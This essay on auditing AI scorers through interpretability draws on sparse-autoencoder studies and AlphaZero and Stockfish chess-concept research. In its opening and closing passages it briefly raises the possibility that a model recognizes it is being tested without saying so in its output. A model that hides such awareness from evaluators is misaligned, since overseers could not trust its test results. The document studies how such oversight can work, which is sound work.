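An auditor who wants to know whether a judge detects that a 90-day limit is missing should delete the limit and run the judge again. Internal readings are most useful for questions that editing the input can't answer, such as whether a model recognized a test without mentioning it in its output, but those readings are also the hardest to check.

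### A feature that seemed to mean good reasoning

Even a feature that clearly separates good outputs from bad ones can have a misleading name. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. They called the groups good and bad reasoning and trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these solutions.

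The groups barely separated when the researchers plotted the solutions using all 16,384 directions. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separate ones, was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when they plotted the solutions again using only the directions that individually distinguished the groups. An auditor who saw only the second plot might conclude that the SAE had found features of good reasoning.

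But the plot showed the same solutions that had been used to select the directions, so some separation was inevitable. The good and bad solutions also differed in form. Of the good solutions, 99% put the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and the median good solution had 1,211 words, compared with 453. A predictor that used only length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70, and one based on words and phrases reached 0.84. No direction in an existing SAE trained on general text separated the groups well enough to pass the same selection test.

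Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, but their evidence shows only that the separation can't count as evidence of good reasoning until someone rules out other explanations. When they removed the cues about structure and final answers from the text, the word-based predictor still had an AUC of 0.83, so the wording must also differ in other ways. Those differences could come from the topic, the difficulty of the problem or the reasoning itself. The team didn't switch off any directions, and each result comes from a single run.

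A direction that seems to detect overclaiming needs the same scrutiny. The auditor can train a baseline on surface features with the same labels, select the direction on one set of summaries and test it on another, and compare sound and overclaiming summaries of similar length and layout. If the direction no longer separates the matched summaries, it was probably responding to length or layout.

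## Why experts struggle to specify learned features

After ruling out length and layout, an auditor still has to work out what a direction responds to, and knowing the subject well may not be enough. Chess offers good evidence of this. Chess programs search through continuations and score the positions they reach. Experts used to write the scoring rules by hand, but the strongest programs now use neural networks that learned to score positions. Although these networks score chess positions rather than AI systems, they are a useful comparison because chess players have spent centuries naming what makes a position good, and researchers can test whether a network's features match those names.

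### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and returns an estimate of the result and a probability for each possible move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network's activations for human concepts.

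The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took some concepts from the hand-written scoring rules of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. One of these is mobility, which reflects how freely the pieces can move. They programmed another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned. A program could therefore label every position without human labelers.

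They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained a linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during AlphaZero's training. A penalty made each probe use only a few of a layer's 16,384 activations. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers. For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by

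r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

AlphaZero trained for a million steps. It learned the value of pieces first, mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. From about step 32,000, many other concepts became easier to predict, and king safety, threats and mobility began to help explain the network's estimate of the result. From step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. A second training run gave very similar results.

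These results are strong evidence that AlphaZero's activations contain information about many human concepts, including complicated ones. Like any probing results, they don't establish that the network uses those concepts. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why experiments can't easily settle it. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king, so changing one concept changes another.

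### What the probes left unexplained

Some concepts were hard to predict at every layer, especially those about pawns. A low r² may mean that the network doesn't represent the concept, that it spreads the information over more activations than the probe can use, or that it represents a similar concept defined differently.

Even the successful probe for Stockfish's total score made systematic errors. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore an imminent capture because its search plays out such exchanges before it scores the position. AlphaZero's search works differently, so its network has to account for these captures.

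McGrath and colleagues also looked for structure without starting from human concepts. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. With 36 patterns in each of 20 layers, they had 720 to interpret. Some were clear. For example, one in the third layer marked the squares that the opponent's pieces could reach, and marked a square more strongly if more pieces could reach it. But most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move, remained unexplained, even though a former world champion was on the team.

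### A network and the rules it replaced

Stockfish allows a more direct comparison because the same program can use either hand-written rules or a network. The rules compute 13 concepts and add them up. When the developers introduced the network, Stockfish's rating rose by 80 Elo points, or an expected score of about 61% against the old version.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, scored 100,000 positions in both ways. They found that the weighted sum of the 13 concepts that best fit the network's scores explained less than half of the variation in those scores. They also estimated how much each concept contributed to explaining each set of scores. The table shows the six largest contributions for the network's scores.

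| Concept | Contribution to the network's scores | Contribution to the hand-written scores |
|---|---|---|
| Material (the value of the pieces) | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (whether an advantage is enough to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (bonuses for certain combinations of pieces) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

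Contributions of this kind should add up to the total share of variation explained. The contributions of all 13 concepts add up to 1.00 for the hand-written scores, as they should, but to 0.75 for the network's scores. That conflicts with the finding that the concepts explain less than half of the variation, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, the experts' concepts leave at least a quarter of the variation unexplained.

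King safety shows the clearest mismatch between the hand-written rules and the network. The elaborate hand-written rule covers weak squares, the pawns sheltering the king and the opponent's attacking chances, yet it contributes little to explaining the network's scores. The network still seems to account for danger to the king. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions in which the two methods differed on who was clearly ahead, and found that the hand-written rule often exaggerated the danger from an immediate attack by a rook or queen, while the network's scores were more realistic. They conclude that the network evaluates king safety better, but they could not write down how it does so.

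### Teaching grandmasters unfamiliar concepts

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used a four-step method to try to extract concepts from AlphaZero that human players don't already have.

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.
2. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a preferred continuation and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every move. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)
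3. They tested whether each direction could be taught. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the direction, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.
4. They tested for novelty by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than activations from human games. This step removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

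Fewer than 1.8% of directions passed both filters. The researchers then made puzzles from the remaining concepts and recruited four of the world's best players, including Kramnik. Each grandmaster solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
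|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

These percentages are based on 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. In total, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. All four players received the lesson, so the improvement could have come from learning a particular concept, getting used to AlphaZero's style, or having an easier second set of puzzles. The test on networks did include a comparison group, and networks trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

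One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, planning to retreat it to the grandmaster's square afterwards. The grandmaster called this idea "clever" after seeing it, and solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

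The concept still has no short name. Schut and colleagues describe it as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description fits a lot of good chess, and a player who had only read it probably couldn't pick out the positions where the concept applies.

### When the vocabulary has no matching term

In the chess studies, experts had no term for most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers, and a familiar term, king safety, only partly matched what the network had learned. A partial match is more likely to mislead an auditor because the label looks right. For example, a direction labelled "hedging" might respond to caution about causes ("may lead to") but not to caution about numbers ("roughly a third"). A specification that listed hedging among the features the judge responds to would then be wrong about numbers, which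 readers would also expect the word to cover.

Starting from known terms also limits what an auditor can find. McGrath and colleagues point out that probing for a fixed list of concepts risks missing everything not on the list. The chess positions they used also came from human games, which may rarely include the situations where AlphaZero plays most unusually.

An auditor can sometimes improve a term by studying where it fails. If the failures have something in common, as the 12 positions with a capturable queen did, the auditor can adjust the definition and train a new probe. This works only when an expert can see what the failures share.

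### When several decompositions fit the same network

Even a complete vocabulary wouldn't determine how to divide a network's activations into features. When people fit factors to a table of scores, different sets of factors predict the same scores. Similarly, sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries with different directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the size of its dictionary. A small SAE may have a single direction for mathematics, while a larger one has separate directions for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. Neither dictionary is wrong, so a question such as "How many features does the judge use?" has no single answer.

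The pressure to use few directions can also leave gaps in a feature. Suppose a model represents any text about mathematics with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the text is about algebra. An algebra text has the activation (1, 1). If an SAE may use only one direction per text, a dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a loss of 1 on this text, because the SAE has to drop one of them. A dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) gives almost no loss, because the SAE can use the second direction with a strength of 1.41. The SAE then doesn't use the mathematics direction (1, 0) for algebra texts, even though they are about mathematics.

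Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which (1, 0) is active on mathematical texts except those about algebra, a pattern called feature absorption. Someone who read only the texts that activate (1, 0) most strongly would label it "mathematics" and miss the exception. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) lists splitting and absorption among the problems that arise when researchers enlarge an SAE.

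A judge of overclaiming could have the same kind of gap. If a separate direction for "hedged drug trial" has absorbed part of "hedging", switching off the "hedging" direction would leave verdicts on drug trials unchanged. An auditor might wrongly conclude that hedging doesn't affect those verdicts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right directions when those directions are known. They made each artificial activation by adding together an average of 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE with dictionaries the same size as the list. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

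When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true directions (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. The researchers then made some directions much rarer than others, as in real language models. All four types now reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%. The directions they found were almost all among the most common.

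Real activations come with no list of true directions to check an SAE against, and the test on artificial data shows that good reconstruction is a poor substitute. The SAEs mostly missed the rare directions, which should especially concern an auditor looking for a rare fault, such as a missing time limit in a summary. However, the artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways, and TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that recovery is possible.

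An SAE's results can also depend on chance. Korznikov and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found SAEs highly sensitive to their settings and random starting values. An auditor should therefore train more than one SAE and check whether a direction of interest reappears, though even then its label could be wrong.

Retraining the network itself can also change its choices. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two of the networks gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave it 6% and 8% and preferred another reply that chess theory rates as about equally good. In the two runs the researchers probed, human concepts had developed similarly, so similar probe results don't guarantee similar choices. A description of one judge's features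 may therefore not apply to its next version.

### When a label fits only the strongest examples

People usually label a direction by reading the texts on which it is most active, but those texts don't show when it fails to respond. Tian and colleagues measured these failures in four steps.

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the direction.
2. Give them to a language model, without any label, and ask for 10 new texts with the same property.
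3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new texts that activate the direction.

They call this share the direction's sensitivity. A direction scores well by staying active across similar texts, so the measure is closer to invariance. It is different from R, which is a judge's sensitivity to edits.

They applied the method to an SAE with about a million directions, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 directions they could test, 1,347 seemed to have clear meanings, scoring at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Among those, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts that should have activated them, and 23 responded to no more than a fifth.

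To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a direction with real examples for the same direction, without knowing whether each text was new or real. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine examples mixed into the test. This is good evidence that the failures were usually due to the direction rather than the text.

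Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 directions to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. An auditor who switches to a larger dictionary to get a more precise concept may therefore find that the concept is less reliable.

Low sensitivity also distorts experiments that switch a direction off. Suppose hedging influences a judge's verdict on 60 summaries, but the direction labelled "hedging" is active on only 30 of them. Switching the direction off can change at most 30 verdicts, so the auditor would underestimate hedging's influence by at least half.

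### When the tests of features need auditing

Researchers use standard tests to decide whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues gave four of these tests to SAEs that had been partly prevented from learning. They used three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions in the dictionary keep their random starting values, and training can adjust only when each one is active.
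- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which texts activate each direction, and training adjusts the activation threshold and the directions themselves.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

The main experiments used activations from Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives the study's headline figures.

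| Test | What it measures | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How well the SAE reconstructs activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | How well descriptions of directions predict when they are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | How well individual directions predict known concepts, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | How precisely changing directions alters the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

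On causal editing, the trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the partly random ones scored 0.73. On the other three tests, the trained SAEs scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher.

The partly random SAEs serve the same purpose as a surface baseline for a set of labels. If an SAE with random directions can pass a test, passing it is weak evidence that an SAE's directions are meaningful.

The comparison is limited because none of the three versions is wholly random; training still adjusts part of each SAE. Even a soft-frozen direction can change considerably, since a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point fixes only 64% of its squared length. Yet in the test with artificial activations, the researchers counted a true direction as found at a similarity of 0.8, and by that standard a soft-frozen direction still counts as its random starting point. The four tests can barely distinguish these versions from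 fully trained SAEs, but this doesn't prove that trained directions are meaningless.

The sensitivity test also needs scrutiny. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 directions and excluded almost 80% because they were too rarely active or often stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. The remaining directions are probably simpler and more common than average, so the 6% may not apply to the excluded ones. The researchers also looked at directions with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores and found that most had a clear meaning, so the automated interpretability test makes mistakes too. Running the sensitivity test on partly random SAEs would show whether it can detect what the four standard tests miss.

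### Learning a concept without naming it

One reply to these difficulties is that people can learn a concept from examples even if they have no word for it. The grandmasters' results partly support this. An auditor could study summaries that strongly activate an unfamiliar direction in a judge, predict the judge's verdicts on new summaries, and check whether the predictions improve.

But Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn, which excluded nearly all of their candidates. Teaching also failed in some cases. For a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle afterwards. The grandmasters in the study were also among the best players in the world, and they spent considerable time on each position.

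A more basic limit is that the model an auditor learns from may be wrong. AlphaZero plays better than any human, so its moves are a reasonable standard for a chess lesson, but a judge's verdicts on overclaiming are not a comparable standard. The judges in the study of controlled edits missed most removed hedges, and an auditor who learned to reproduce their verdicts would learn to miss them too. This would help the auditor predict the judge and design harder tests for it, but not recognize overclaiming.

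### Specifying behaviour instead of features

Another reply is that experts don't need to name features, because they can specify what a scorer should do. Kramnik did something similar when he compared versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He received 100 games between the versions from steps 16,000 and 32,000, and 100 for each of two later pairs. He gave his assessment before seeing the probe results.

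Kramnik thought that the earliest version valued the pieces only crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. Both observations fit the order in which the probes had found those concepts. He also suggested that AlphaZero learned tactical skills before positional ones. McGrath and colleagues tested this by having successive versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the positional games. Between steps 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123 respectively. They regard the small differences between the tactical and positional gains as only circumstantial evidence, but the example shows that people can test an expert's description of behaviour without reading any activations.

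The overclaiming specification likewise defines correct verdicts by meaning and leaves open how the judge reaches them. Specialists can label known-answer items and decide which edits are harmless without knowing anything about the judge's internal features.

This reply holds when experts can recognize a correct verdict and the test cases resemble the cases that matter, but it is weaker for unusual cases. An auditor who knows that a judge relies on the word "may" can predict that it will miss an exaggerated summary that is hedged. Knowing only that the judge got 38 of 40 items right doesn't allow that prediction unless one of the items tests it.

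### Using an imperfect feature to predict

A feature can also be useful without an accurate name. In the sparse probing test, partly random SAEs scored 0.69 and trained ones 0.72, so a direction doesn't need to be one of the network's true features to help predict a concept. A hospital could use a direction that loosely tracks overclaiming to choose which summaries a specialist should read first. It would need to know how many overclaiming summaries the direction flags and how many others it flags by mistake, and it could measure both on a labelled sample.

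However, a probe can be accurate on average and still make errors that matter. The probe for Stockfish's total score had an r² above 0.75 but was badly wrong in positions where a queen was about to be captured. The hospital may care more about whether a direction misses overclaims about drug doses than about its overall accuracy. It should therefore check the important kinds of error separately, and repeat the check when the summarizer or the type of study changes.

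Good prediction also doesn't justify using the direction's label as an explanation. If the direction responds to short summaries, which happen to overclaim more often, it will stop predicting overclaiming when a developer makes the summaries longer. A developer who trains a summarizer to lower the direction's activation may produce longer summaries that overclaim just as much.

### When nobody can label the right answer

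All of these replies depend on some way of checking answers. In chess, the result of the game provides one. Even if no grandmaster can tell which of two moves is better, researchers can play a thousand games from each and count the wins. Some AI evaluations have a similar check, such as whether a program runs or whether a forecast turns out to be right.

Other constructs have no known answers to check a feature against. If a model may have recognized a test without mentioning it, nobody knows whether it did, so an internal reading can't be checked. Even for overclaiming, annotators disagreed about whether adding a short explanation changes a claim. In such cases, an expert can't write test items with known answers, and a researcher can't measure how well a feature predicts the construct. People could still learn to imitate the scorer, but they wouldn't know whether they were learning the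 construct or the scorer's mistakes.

Agreement between scorers doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, because they may share the same errors. An evaluator can instead make a narrower claim that doesn't depend on knowing the correct verdict. For example, an auditor could report that a judge flags 30% fewer summaries after someone adds "may" to the summaries' main conclusions. Anyone with access to the judge can verify that figure, even if specialists disagree about which summaries overclaim.
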